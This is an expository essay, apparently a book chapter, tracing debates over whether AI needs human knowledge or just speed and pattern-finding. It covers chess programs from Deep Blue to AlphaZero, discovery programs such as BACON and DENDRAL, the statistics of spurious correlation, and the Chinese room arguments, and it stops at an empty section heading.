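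Lighthill found that programs succeeded only when people had built in a lot of detailed knowledge, as in one that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. He used chess as a test case. After 25 years of work, the best programs played like experienced members of an English county club, and masters beat them easily. He credited even this success mostly to the people who had worked out how to score positions, since the computer only followed their instructions quickly and reliably. The report badly damaged confidence in AI among British academics and the council for almost a decade.

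The American AI researcher John McCarthy remarked in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and referred to no specific papers. Lighthill was still right about the combinatorial explosion, as the chess calculation shows. But it doesn't follow that the knowledge needed to control it must come from people. Lighthill mentioned the alternative, programs that learn, only to report that nobody then considered them applicable to chess.

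### What chess masters see

The masters who beat those programs examined very few positions. According to Newell and Simon, grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches, while programs of the time sometimes explored a million or more. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud over a position. The grandmasters chose better moves than other strong players, though they didn't consider more moves or look much further ahead. They could also rebuild a position almost perfectly from memory after seeing it for a few seconds.

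In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon tested what this memory consists of. They showed positions from real games, with about 25 pieces each, to a master, a good amateur and a beginner for five seconds at a time. The master replaced about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces over the board at random, all three players replaced only about three or four correctly.

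If the master had taken in information faster or had a larger memory, he should have kept his lead on the scrambled boards. His advantage must have come mainly from knowing the arrangements that occur in real games. Three people are a small sample, and later studies found that strong players keep a slight advantage on scrambled boards, but their advantage on real positions is still much larger. Newell and Simon estimated that a master needs around 50,000 patterns, each linked to moves worth considering. The experiments therefore support pattern-finding over speed as an explanation of chess skill. However, the patterns are specific to chess, and masters need years of play to learn them.

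### Deep Blue

Newell and Simon warned against relying on the brute force of even the fastest computers, though they admitted that no known theory ruled out playing good chess that way. Chess programmers were about to try it. In the late 1970s, the program Chess 4.5 suggested that fast hardware might achieve more than imitating human thought could, and special-purpose machines soon became the strongest computer players. Hsu set out to see what would happen if he made such a machine a thousand times faster.

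His work led to IBM's Deep Blue. The 1997 version had 480 chess chips and examined about 200 million positions a second, or nearly 40 billion for each move. It normally searched about 12 moves ahead, and up to about 40 in lines where the opponent had little choice. With ideal pruning, it could have searched 12 moves ahead by examining less than a tenth as many positions, but it also had to follow captures and forcing lines, and it couldn't always examine the best move first.

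Speed alone was not enough to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996. Deep Blue was level with him after four games of their first match, but he then worked out its weaknesses and won the last two easily. For the rematch, Hsu's team gave chess knowledge priority over speed. They put as much knowledge as they could onto the chips and made the weight of each feature of a position adjustable, so that they could change the machine's play between games. They could have made Deep Blue two to four times faster with more work on the software, but they spent the time on chess knowledge. Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997.

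Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* counts this as a victory of massive search over human knowledge, whereas Hsu describes a team that needed both. The match does show that speed can make up for missing knowledge, though Deep Blue had to examine 40 billion positions where a grandmaster might examine a hundred. Speed is also a bigger advantage when people have less time to think. A computer first beat a grandmaster in 1977, in a game with five minutes per player, but none did so in a game of normal length until 1988.

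### AlphaZero

For the next twenty years, the best programs still judged positions by features that people had chosen, such as the safety of the king. AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind, started with only the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its neural network, which takes a position as input and produces a probability for each legal move, p, and a forecast of the result, v, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The program then explores possible continuations, favouring moves that have a high probability, have led to good forecasts and haven't been explored much. It plays the move it has explored most, or chooses at random in proportion to how much it has explored each one.

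AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. After each game, the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)<sup>2</sup> − π · log p,

plus a small penalty that keeps the network's internal numbers from growing too large. Here z is the actual result and π is the share of the exploration that each move received. The first part penalizes wrong forecasts. The second pulls the network's first impression of a position towards the choice it reached after searching, so the next search starts from better guesses.

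AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, with a minute for each move. It won 28, drew 72 and lost none, though it examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million, or 875 times as many. The same method, trained separately for each game, also beat the champion program at shogi, or Japanese chess. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives shogi about 10<sup>71</sup> possible positions, compared with 10<sup>47</sup> for chess, and calls AlphaZero the first program to be both general and strong.

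Learned judgement can therefore replace most of the speed, measured in positions per second. A comparison of operations per second favours AlphaZero less, because running a large neural network on one position takes far more arithmetic than Stockfish's simple scoring did. AlphaZero also needed 5,000 specialized chips to generate its practice games before the match. Turing was right that a machine could learn what nobody knew how to program, but the learning took far more computing than any machine of 1950 could have supplied.

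The strongest programs have since combined the two approaches. Stockfish 17, which *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) calls the strongest engine of its time, still relied on fast alpha-beta search but used a small neural network to help score positions.

### Playing without looking ahead

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a transformer to play chess without search. They took ten million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates at a twentieth of a second each, or about 24 years of computing if done one at a time. The transformer learned to reproduce these estimates. To play, it rates each legal move and picks the one with the highest rating, without examining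 the opponent's possible replies.

The model earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, each of which required finding the whole sequence of moves. Only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it can't have memorized most of the answers.

Its rating against other programs was only 2299. This is a large drop, since a 400-point gap means the stronger player should score about ten times as many points as the weaker one. The two ratings may not be comparable, because most people on Lichess rarely play programs. But the network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which may hurt it more against programs. And when several moves look winning, it can switch between plans and never finish the game. People often resign in such positions, but programs play on. The researchers partly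 fixed this by letting Stockfish choose among the winning moves, which brought back a little search.

Search still helps a great deal. In the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, rated 2418 using only its network's forecasts and 2858 when it also searched just 400 simulated continuations per move. Stockfish, given 1.5 seconds per position, rated 2935, so it should take about 97% of the points from the searchless network.

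The searchless network's skill also comes from search that Stockfish did beforehand, and its makers think a network trained this way is unlikely to become much better than Stockfish. Leela's networks learn from their own games instead. One of them plays at grandmaster level without search, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), though its training also used search. A related Leela design, described in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), outplays Ruoss's networks of similar size with less computation. Ruoss and his colleagues attribute this to clever adaptations to chess, so human knowledge of the game still saves computation.

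These networks may do more than recognize patterns. Ruoss's team compared small networks of equal size and found that those with 16 layers of processing did much better than those with two or four, but 32 layers did not improve results further. Extra layers might let a network work through a few moves internally without being programmed to search.

### Why chess is a favourable case

All of these programs benefited from the short, exact rules of chess, which let a program work out the position after any move without error. Lighthill noted that researchers liked games because they leave room for ingenuity without wasting effort on inessential detail. Practice games require only computing time. AlphaZero trained on 44 million of them, while a person who played ten games a day for 70 years would play about 250,000. The rules also determine who has won, so a program can learn from every game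 without a human judge. Mathematics has a similar advantage where a computer can check a proof with little computation.

Biologists have no complete set of rules from which a program could calculate what a cell will do next. If each experiment took three weeks, a laboratory running 1,000 at a time would need about 2,500 years to complete 44 million. An experiment's result is also not always clearly good or bad, since a drug can shrink a tumour without helping the patient live longer.

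## Programs that look for discoveries in data, since 1965

The second of the four claims is that intelligence is pattern-finding. Researchers have been building programs to find patterns in scientific data since 1965, when the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum started DENDRAL at Stanford University. The program was designed to infer a molecule's structure from the readings of a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules into fragments and weighs them. It listed the ways the molecule's atoms could be joined, ruled out structures that clashed with the readings, predicted the fragments each remaining structure would produce, and ranked the structures by how well those predictions matched the readings.

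Chemists supplied DENDRAL's rules about how molecules break. A companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, inferred such rules from the readings of known molecules. In 1976 its makers published some of the rules it had found in a chemistry journal. These rules covered only a family of steroids, but they were new to chemists.

### How BACON found Kepler's law

In the late 1970s Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and others wrote BACON, a series of programs that searched data for numerical laws with no built-in knowledge of physics. One test case was Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the time it takes to orbit. *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery* (Langley and Zytkow, 1988) describes the simple rules BACON used. If two quantities rose together, it divided one by the other. If one rose as the other fell, it multiplied them. If a quantity stayed constant, it reported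 this as a law.

The table applies these rules to modern values like those in Wolfram (2019), *Rediscovering Kepler’s Third Law*. Distances are in multiples of the Earth's distance from the Sun, and periods are in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D<sup>2</sup>/P | D<sup>3</sup>/P<sup>2</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.607 | 0.622 | 1.000 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 1.000 |
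| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.234 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.863 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so the program divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies them to get D<sup>2</sup>/P. This rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies these two terms to get D<sup>3</sup>/P<sup>2</sup>, which is almost the same for every planet. The cube of the distance is therefore proportional to the square of the period, as Kepler found in the 1610s.

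Jupiter's value is about 0.1% too high. BACON treats deviations within a margin set by its user as noise, but most of this one is real. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, and Newton's more general version of Kepler's law includes the planet's mass. A program with a wide enough margin will find Kepler's law but miss this clue to Newton's version.

### Who chose the numbers

BACON was given only the two quantities that matter, each planet's distance and period. Whoever chose them, and left out each planet's size, colour and number of moons, had already done much of the searching. If a law can combine quantities only by multiplying them, each raised to a whole-number power from −3 to 3, there are 48 combinations to try with two quantities and about 282 million with ten.

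The historian of science Albrecht Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, adds that the data were too clean. The first version of BACON worked on three imaginary planets, with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27, which fit Kepler's third law exactly. A later version found the law of refraction, which describes how light bends when it enters water, but it had been given the sines of the angles instead of the angles themselves. Since the law is that the ratio of these sines is constant, the program started with most of the answer.

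Heeffer also looked at the measurements that scholars really had. For centuries their main source was a set of tables by the Greek astronomer Ptolemy. For light passing from air into water, Ptolemy's angles of refraction, r, fit the following formula perfectly at all eight angles of incidence, i, from 10 to 80 degrees:

r = 0.825i − 0.0025i<sup>2</sup>

The formula is wrong, but it fits the table because each step is exactly half a degree smaller than the one before. Heeffer traces this pattern to a Babylonian way of constructing astronomical tables. A program searching for regularities in the best data of the time could have found a perfect one that came from the table-maker's arithmetic and had little to do with light.

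Kepler also didn't begin with a short list of formulas. William Whewell, a nineteenth-century historian of science, pointed out that comparing powers of two quantities seems obvious only to people who are used to algebra, which had not yet replaced geometry in Kepler's time. Kepler's ideas about how the Sun might push the planets, though vague or mistaken, shaped the formulas he tried.

Langley, Simon and their colleagues treated finding laws in data as only a small part of science in the 1987 book that Heeffer criticizes. They guessed that it might take up 1 to 10% of a scientist's time. One version of BACON also partly answers the complaint about chosen variables. According to Langley, in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3*, that version could identify and ignore irrelevant variables, and it rediscovered forms of Ohm's law and the ideal gas law as well as Kepler's. It also used realistic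 planetary data.

Simon and Yulin Qin then tested whether people could do what BACON did. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, they gave 14 people the planetary figures without saying what the numbers were. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close, using rules of thumb similar to BACON's. So getting from clean columns to a formula doesn't require genius or knowledge of astronomy. But like BACON, these people started with the right two columns, so the experiment doesn't answer the objection about who chose those columns. If the estimate of 1 to 10% is right, a program that did this step instantly would let a scientist get at most about 11% more done.

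### Joining separate literatures

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, looked for patterns in published papers rather than in measurements. If one group of papers shows that A affects B, and another group shows that B affects C, then A may affect C even if nobody has considered the two together. Swanson called such links "undiscovered public knowledge".

Swanson's first example, from 1986, concerned Raynaud's disease, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes tighten painfully in the cold. Papers on the disease reported that patients' blood was unusually thick, that their platelets clumped together easily and that their vessels narrowed easily. Papers on fish oil reported that it improved all three. There were about 2,000 articles on the disease and 1,000 on fish oil, but when Swanson searched a set of 489 articles, only two connected the subjects. He proposed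 fish oil as a treatment. In 1988 he found eleven such indirect links between magnesium deficiency and migraine.

*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes a trial that randomly assigned 32 patients to fish oil or olive oil. Some had the primary form of the condition, which occurs on its own, and others had the secondary form, which results from another illness. Among patients with the primary form, cold no longer triggered an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients with the secondary form didn't benefit.

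The researchers gave the difference a p-value of 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least as large about 5% of the time. By a direct count, though, if six of the 20 primary patients were going to improve anyway, chance would put at least five of them in the fish-oil group about 12% of the time. The fish-oil group's clearly higher finger blood pressure in cold water is better evidence. Still, PeaceHealth's *Raynaud’s Disease (Holistic)* gives fish oil two stars out of three, its rating for contradictory, insufficient or preliminary evidence.

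Magnesium has a mixed record too. In one 1996 trial, migraine attacks fell by 42% with magnesium and 16% with a placebo, but in another trial that year magnesium did no better than a placebo. American neurologists later rated it "probably effective" for preventing migraine. Swanson's two best-known ideas were both worth testing, but neither became a major treatment.

There seems to be no reliable figure for how many such links fail. Few ever reach a trial, and developers often test new programs on the links that Swanson already found. For example, Cameron, Bodenreider and colleagues (2013) recovered the fish-oil link semi-automatically in *A graph-based recovery and decomposition of Swanson's hypothesis using semantic predications*. This shows that software can do some of Swanson's reading, as AI agents now do on a much larger scale, but it doesn't show how often a new link would prove correct.

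Most links probably fail, because they multiply quickly and the reasoning behind them is weak. Aspirin lowers fever, and malaria causes fever, but aspirin doesn't cure malaria. If a disease is linked to 100 bodily changes and each change is linked to 100 substances, there are 10,000 chains to consider, and someone has to judge which ones are worth testing in an experiment.

### Adam and the materials study

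The robot scientist Adam, which Ross King and his colleagues at Aberystwyth University described in 2009, could also run experiments. Biologists knew that certain chemical reactions took place in baker's yeast but not which genes produced the enzymes responsible. Adam had a computer model of yeast metabolism and a database of genes from other organisms. It looked for yeast genes that resembled genes with a known role elsewhere, proposed that they did the same job, and chose experiments to test this. Its robots then grew yeast strains that each lacked one of these genes, with and without added nutrients, and measured their growth.

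Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and its experiments supported 12 that were new. King's team confirmed some of the results by hand. Adam could start more than 1,000 experiments a day, though each took up to five days because the yeast needed time to grow. Removing a gene is an intervention, so Adam avoided much of the difficulty of inferring causes from patterns alone. But people had built the model of metabolism and chosen a type of question that could be answered by measuring growth.

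In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan, Anubhav Jain and others at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory came closer to pure pattern-finding by training a program on 3.3 million abstracts, mostly from materials science, without teaching it any chemistry. The program gave each word a list of numbers and adjusted them until they predicted which words appeared nearby, so words used in similar contexts ended up with similar numbers. The researchers then ranked materials by their similarity to the word "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. This in effect automated Swanson's method, because a material could rank highly even if no abstract had ever mentioned it with that word, as long as both appeared near the same other terms.

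To test the rankings, the team trained the program only on abstracts published before a given year and compared its predictions with later research. Its top 50 candidates were about eight times as likely as randomly chosen materials to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years. The program successfully predicted what scientists would study, which isn't quite the same as predicting which materials work well. Some of the candidates may already have been obvious to specialists.

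### The end of theory

In his 2008 essay, Anderson argued that with petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) scientists could stop looking for models, because "correlation is enough". His main example was the biologist Craig Venter, who found thousands of unknown species by sequencing DNA from seawater and air. Anderson conceded that Venter could say almost nothing about how these species looked or lived. He also attributed to Peter Norvig, Google's research director, the remark that people can increasingly succeed without models. Norvig denied saying this and called the remark silly.

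In *What Good is a Theory?* (2008), the physicist Sean Carroll replied with the example of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. It was going to produce about ten petabytes of data a second but store only 15 petabytes a year, the output of a second and a half. Physicists therefore had to decide beforehand which collisions to keep, guided by theory. Biologists face a similar problem when they choose which molecules to measure, in which cells and when.

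Chance is a more general problem. Suppose researchers compare patients with healthy people on each of 20,000 genes and count a difference as a hit if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Even if no gene is related to the disease, they should expect about 1,000 hits. If they test pairs of genes instead, they should expect about ten million false hits from about 200 million pairs, and a faster computer would find them sooner.

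Suppose that 100 of the genes are involved and that the test detects 80% of them. It finds 80 genes that are involved and 995 that aren't, so only 7% of the hits are real. But the researchers can test the hits again on new people, and then test those that pass on a third group.

| Round | Real hits | False hits | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80 | 995 | 7% |
| Second group | 64 | 50 | 56% |
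| Third group | 51 | 2 | 95% |

Checking hits against fresh data therefore removes most of the false ones, but it also loses almost half of the real genes. Researchers can also use a stricter threshold from the start. A threshold of 0.00025% (5% divided by 20,000) leaves at most a 5% chance of even one false hit, but researchers then need many more patients to detect weak effects. More data makes it easier to tell real effects from chance when it comes from more patients, but more measurements on each patient create more opportunities for false hits.

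Genetics offers some support for Anderson's view. Researchers used to pick a few genes that theory connected with a disease, and many of their findings failed to replicate. They did better when they scanned the whole genome without a hypothesis, set a very strict statistical threshold and checked the hits in new groups of people.

### Patterns that have to be there

Calude and Longo (2016), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, argue that large datasets must contain meaningless regularities, whatever the data are about. For example, the row 01100110 has no three identical digits that are equally spaced, but adding either a 0 or a 1 creates them. If the ninth digit is 0, the first, fifth and ninth digits are all 0, and if it is 1, the third, sixth and ninth are all 1. All 512 possible rows of nine zeros and ones contain such a pattern. A theorem from the 1920s extends this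 to patterns of any length and any number of different symbols, as long as the row is long enough.

They also show that almost every long row of digits is random, meaning that no program much shorter than the row can produce it. They call a correlation spurious if it appears in randomly generated data, and conclude that most correlations in big databases are spurious.

Calude and Longo's argument proves less than it seems to. The theorem guarantees that some pattern exists, but long patterns may require an enormous number of rows, and a pattern that appears in every dataset wouldn't impress a careful statistician. The claim about randomness counts all possible databases equally, whereas real ones record a world with plenty of order. They are right that finding a pattern proves nothing by itself, but the gene example shows this more simply.

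Their argument about prediction is more relevant to biology. Forecasting by finding a similar moment in the past works only if there was one. For example, 100 numbered balls start in one of two urns, and every second someone picks a number at random and moves that ball to the other urn. On average, it takes about 2<sup>100</sup> seconds, or three trillion times the age of the universe, for all the balls to return to the first urn. A cell has far more than 100 parts, so any database is very unlikely to ever contain an exact match for its state.

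But a forecaster may not need an exact match. After a while each urn will nearly always hold between 40 and 60 balls, and anyone can predict that without knowing where each ball is. The argument rules out forecasting by simple lookup, but it doesn't settle how much of a cell's behaviour depends on a few such totals and how much depends on the details.

### Two stories, one set of correlations

Researchers can draw the wrong conclusion about cause from a correlation that passes every statistical check. Suppose that patients with more of a certain protein in their blood also have more inflammation and more pain. The protein might cause inflammation, which causes pain, or inflammation might cause both the pain and the rise in the protein. If the effects have suitable strengths, both explanations produce exactly the same correlations: 0.8 between protein and inflammation, 0.5 between inflammation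 and pain, and 0.4 (0.8 × 0.5) between protein and pain. Under both, protein and pain are unrelated among patients with equal inflammation.

A drug that lowers the protein by one standard deviation separates the two stories.

| | Protein causes inflammation | Inflammation raises protein |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations before the drug | 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 |
| Change in inflammation | −0.8 | 0 |
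| Change in pain | −0.4 | 0 |

With data from a million more untreated patients, researchers could measure the three correlations more precisely but still couldn't tell which explanation is true. If the second is true, the drug is useless. A drug that reduced inflammation directly would relieve pain in either case, so researchers don't always need to know which explanation is true.

Levels of C-reactive protein tend to be higher in people who later develop heart disease. Some people inherit gene variants that keep their levels high throughout life. In 2011 a large collaboration reported that these people didn't have more heart disease, so the protein itself is probably not an important cause. The inherited variants could take the place of an experiment only because the researchers could assume that they didn't affect the heart in some other way.

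The philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch argues in *Big Data and Causation* that machine learning can find causes by comparing cases, because a factor is causally relevant if it makes a difference when everything else stays the same. Large datasets offer more such comparisons, but someone still has to know that nothing else relevant changed, and that is often doubtful in a hospital database.

Experiments can settle such questions without much theory. Calude and Longo mention that tenth-century Chinese doctors noticed a mild case of smallpox protected people from a severe one. Doctors later confirmed this by deliberately infecting large numbers of people, many centuries before anyone knew about viruses. A correlation followed by a good experiment is often enough, although Anderson was wrong to treat correlation alone as sufficient.

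### Back to the orbits

An experiment shows what happens in the conditions tested. Knowing the law behind the pattern helps predict what will happen in new conditions. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits predicted positions almost perfectly but failed to find the law of gravity, producing nonsensical formulas instead.

They found a likely reason by training networks to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the moves so far, then training them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained errors, but even then they frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real board. The networks had apparently kept the information needed to predict legal moves and lost other details of the board.

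The same may have happened with the orbits. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, so a list of positions contains little information about the mass, even though the force on the planet depends on it. The comparison model that recovered Newton's law received the masses directly, which made its task easier. It is unclear how much of the failure this explains.

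The 2026 reply by Liu and colleagues got a different result by limiting the network to two past positions. When positions are recorded at short, equal intervals, Newton's laws give approximately

next position = current position + (current position − previous position) + acceleration × (time step)<sup>2</sup>.

The part in brackets continues the planet's motion in a straight line, and the acceleration, the force divided by the planet's mass, bends that path. A network that has only the last two positions therefore has to compute something equivalent to the force. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse instead, which forecasts better because it averages out noise over many points.

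The researchers supplied an important piece of physics when they chose the number two. This was the same kind of help as giving BACON the right columns, but much less of it, because they didn't give the network the rule that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. Their test was also easier in that each simulation had one planet and a sun of fixed strength, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass.

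The two teams also measured different things. Liu's team showed that a simple formula could calculate the force from the network's internal activity. Vafa's team had already argued that this kind of result doesn't show which information a network uses, so they trained their network on new tasks and examined its answers. Liu's network has not passed that test. His team suspects that a network that has learned the force will handle unfamiliar situations better, but calls this speculation.

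Researchers can also give a network more physics from the start. In 2023, Pablo Lemos and others used a network with Newton's laws of motion built in to recover his law of gravitation from orbital data.

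## Philosophers on whether speed is enough, since 1980

A network can forecast orbits almost perfectly without having found the law of gravity. Philosophers have long asked whether a machine that gives the right answers must also understand them, and they have debated the question intensely since 1980. Some think the machine's speed or the amount of memory it needs matters.

### The Chinese room

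The American philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English and sheets of Chinese writing, which he can't read. When people outside pass in more sheets, he compares the shapes of the symbols and follows the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. Unknown to him, the sheets contain a story and questions about it, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant ate his burnt hamburger. His replies are as good as a native speaker's, yet he still doesn't understand Chinese. A computer running the same program does only what he does, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

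Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set out the argument in steps:

1. Computer programs manipulate symbols purely by their form.
2. Minds have contents, meaning that their thoughts are about something.
3. Manipulating symbols by their form isn't enough to give them meaning.
4. Therefore, running a program isn't enough to have a mind.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so critics have to reject one of them. Many reject the premise that manipulating symbols isn't enough for meaning, which the room is meant to support. They say the man is only part of a system, and the whole system, including the rule book and stacks of paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorize the rule book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But this reply assumes that a person understands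 everything that goes on in their own head. People's brains constantly calculate how to keep them upright, and few people could explain the calculation.

Searle's argument is about what intelligence consists of, and has little bearing on what machines could achieve in biology. His room answers questions perfectly, so if he is right, a machine could correctly answer every question about a cell without understanding any of its answers. He also considered brains to be machines, thought that other machines might be able to think, and had no objection to computers as tools for studying the mind.

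### Thinking fast enough

If Searle's argument works, it works at any speed. A man who followed the rules a billion times faster would still see only meaningless shapes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, argued that speed matters all the same:

1. To guide a body through the world, a system must work out what is happening soon enough to respond.
2. Two machines can run the same program at such different speeds that only one of them manages this.
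3. Therefore, the right program isn't enough for this kind of intelligence. It also has to run fast enough.

Dennett compares two machines that run the same program, one a million times slower than the other. The slow one needs more than eleven days to do the thinking the fast one does in a second, so it could never cross a busy road. He would call only the fast machine a mind. He judges speed relative to events. If everything that mattered happened a hundred times more slowly, a mind could slow down a hundredfold without loss.

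This weakens Searle's claim that the room could pass for a native speaker. Suppose the rule book requires 200 billion simple operations for each word, roughly what a language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers needs. At one operation a second, the man would take more than 6,000 years per word. But Searle can still imagine a faster man and ask whether the symbols mean anything to that man. Dennett doesn't think this is a separate question, because in his view the right program running on a fast enough machine has all the meaning there is. Dennett later complained that Searle had never answered the essay.

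Dennett also speculated that only living brains might be fast enough. He cited an estimate that the brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, 100,000 times as many as the best parallel computers of the day. A single AI chip can now perform about that many simple operations a second, so this part of his argument is much weaker. However, he warned that the estimate for the brain might be far too low.

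Dennett's main argument holds up, but it shows only that intelligence requires a minimum speed. A pedestrian who notices a car within a fifth of a second can step out of its way. Noticing it a thousand times faster would only let the pedestrian avoid the same car. Dennett gives no reason to think that speed beyond what a task requires means more intelligence.

### The luminous room

In *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), Paul and Patricia Churchland challenged Searle with an argument about light that had the same form as his.

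| | Chinese room | Luminous room |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Programs manipulate symbols by their form | Electricity and magnetism are forces |
| Premise | Minds have contents | The essential property of light is luminance |
| Premise | Symbols alone aren't enough for contents | Forces alone aren't enough for luminance |
| Conclusion | Programs aren't enough for minds | Electricity and magnetism aren't enough for light |

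In 1864 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A sceptic could have tested this by waving a magnet in a dark room, which should produce such waves according to Maxwell's theory, and seen that the room stayed dark. The sceptic would have been wrong to reject the theory, because the waves were there, but a hand moves the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>, to make them visible. If Maxwell had pointed this out, the sceptic might have replied that speed is irrelevant, as Searle does about the Chinese room.

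The comparison shows that people can't trust their impression of a very slow process, but it doesn't show that a faster room would understand Chinese. Physicists confirmed Maxwell's idea by showing that electromagnetic waves behave exactly as light does, and nobody has a comparable theory of how symbols acquire meaning. Searle also argued that symbols, unlike electromagnetic radiation, have no physical powers of their own, since the same program can run on silicon chips or on beer cans. If he is right, running a program faster doesn't change anything that could give its symbols meaning.

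The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese. They thought programs that follow rules one step at a time had the wrong design. As evidence, they noted that computers of the time took far longer than the brain to recognize objects, even though signals travelled about a million times faster in computers. They attributed the difference to the brain's ability to process millions of signals at once. Although the brain's elementary operations were slower, this method gave it greater throughput and suited the task.

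### Every answer stored in advance

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used "intelligent" to mean able to think, not cleverer than others. He described a machine that needs hardly any processing. Suppose a team lists every possible hour-long typed conversation between two people in which one side's remarks are all sensible. To keep the answers consistent, the team might choose whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say. After each remark from a judge, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one and types its next sentence.

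Block's machine could pass for a person for an hour, but it only looks things up, and Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who would seem brilliant to anyone who saw only the moves. Block concludes that sensible behaviour isn't enough for intelligence, which also depends on how a system produces its behaviour.

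No one could build the full list. A 100-word conversation with 1,000 choices for each word has 1,000<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>300</sup>, possible versions. The observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. If each atom stored one conversation, there would be too few atoms for every 27-word conversation, and a universe with 1,000 times as many atoms would allow only one more word. Storing a single reply to each remark would shorten the list, since only the judge's words would add possibilities. If half of the words are the judge's, 10<sup>150</sup> conversations remain. Block himself roughly estimated 10<sup>1500</sup> for a full hour.

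Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition. That is a fair answer to anyone who defines intelligence as the capacity for sensible behaviour, but less relevant to real machines, since any that can hold a long conversation must work in some other way. Dennett therefore suggested adding to the definition that the system must avoid the combinatorial explosion.

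Block pointed out that this already concedes his main claim, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the machine. He also found the condition unclear. If a system only has to postpone the explosion until the end of the test, a cleverly shortened list might qualify. But if it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not, since human brains may also only postpone it.

### Economy as a sign of understanding

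The work some methods require grows as a fixed power of the problem's length, such as its square, while for others, such as Block's list, it grows exponentially. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that philosophers should pay attention to the gap between these two kinds of growth. The table compares Block's list with an imaginary program whose work grows as the square of the number of words.

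| Words in the conversation | Entries in the list | Steps for the program |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10<sup>30</sup> | 100 |
| 100 | 10<sup>300</sup> | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10<sup>3,000</sup> | 1,000,000 |

With a machine a million times more powerful, the list could cover two more words, while the program could cover a conversation 1,000 times as long.

Many of Searle's critics had used this difference against him. They accepted that a giant list wouldn't understand Chinese, but objected that Searle's story leads readers to picture something equally simple. A program small enough to exist, they argued, would need abstract concepts and the ability to learn and reason, because nothing else could explain its small size. Aaronson found this reply extremely interesting but was reluctant to say whether efficiency separates a mind from a list. He claimed, more modestly, that since an imaginary list could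 pass for a person, anyone who says no computer ever will must argue that it would take too many resources. Today's chatbots count against that argument, because they can discuss almost anything at length with a tiny fraction of the storage the list would need.

Aaronson also uses prime numbers to show how efficiency matters to knowledge. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2<sup>43,112,609</sup> − 1. The phrase "the first prime larger than that" also specifies exactly one number, and a program could eventually find it, but nobody would call that number known. Aaronson suggests that the difference is having a fast procedure for writing out the digits. Similarly, "the first molecule on an alphabetical list of all molecules that cures Alzheimer's disease" describes a drug, if one exists, but doesn't give anyone a cure.

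However, a program's economy is weaker evidence of understanding than Searle's critics hoped. A compact program must exploit some regularity in its subject, but it may not be the one people have in mind. The orbit-forecasting network, for instance, was compact but hadn't found the law of gravity. Searle could also put the most efficient program possible into his rule book and understand no more Chinese than before.

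### A dog at high speed

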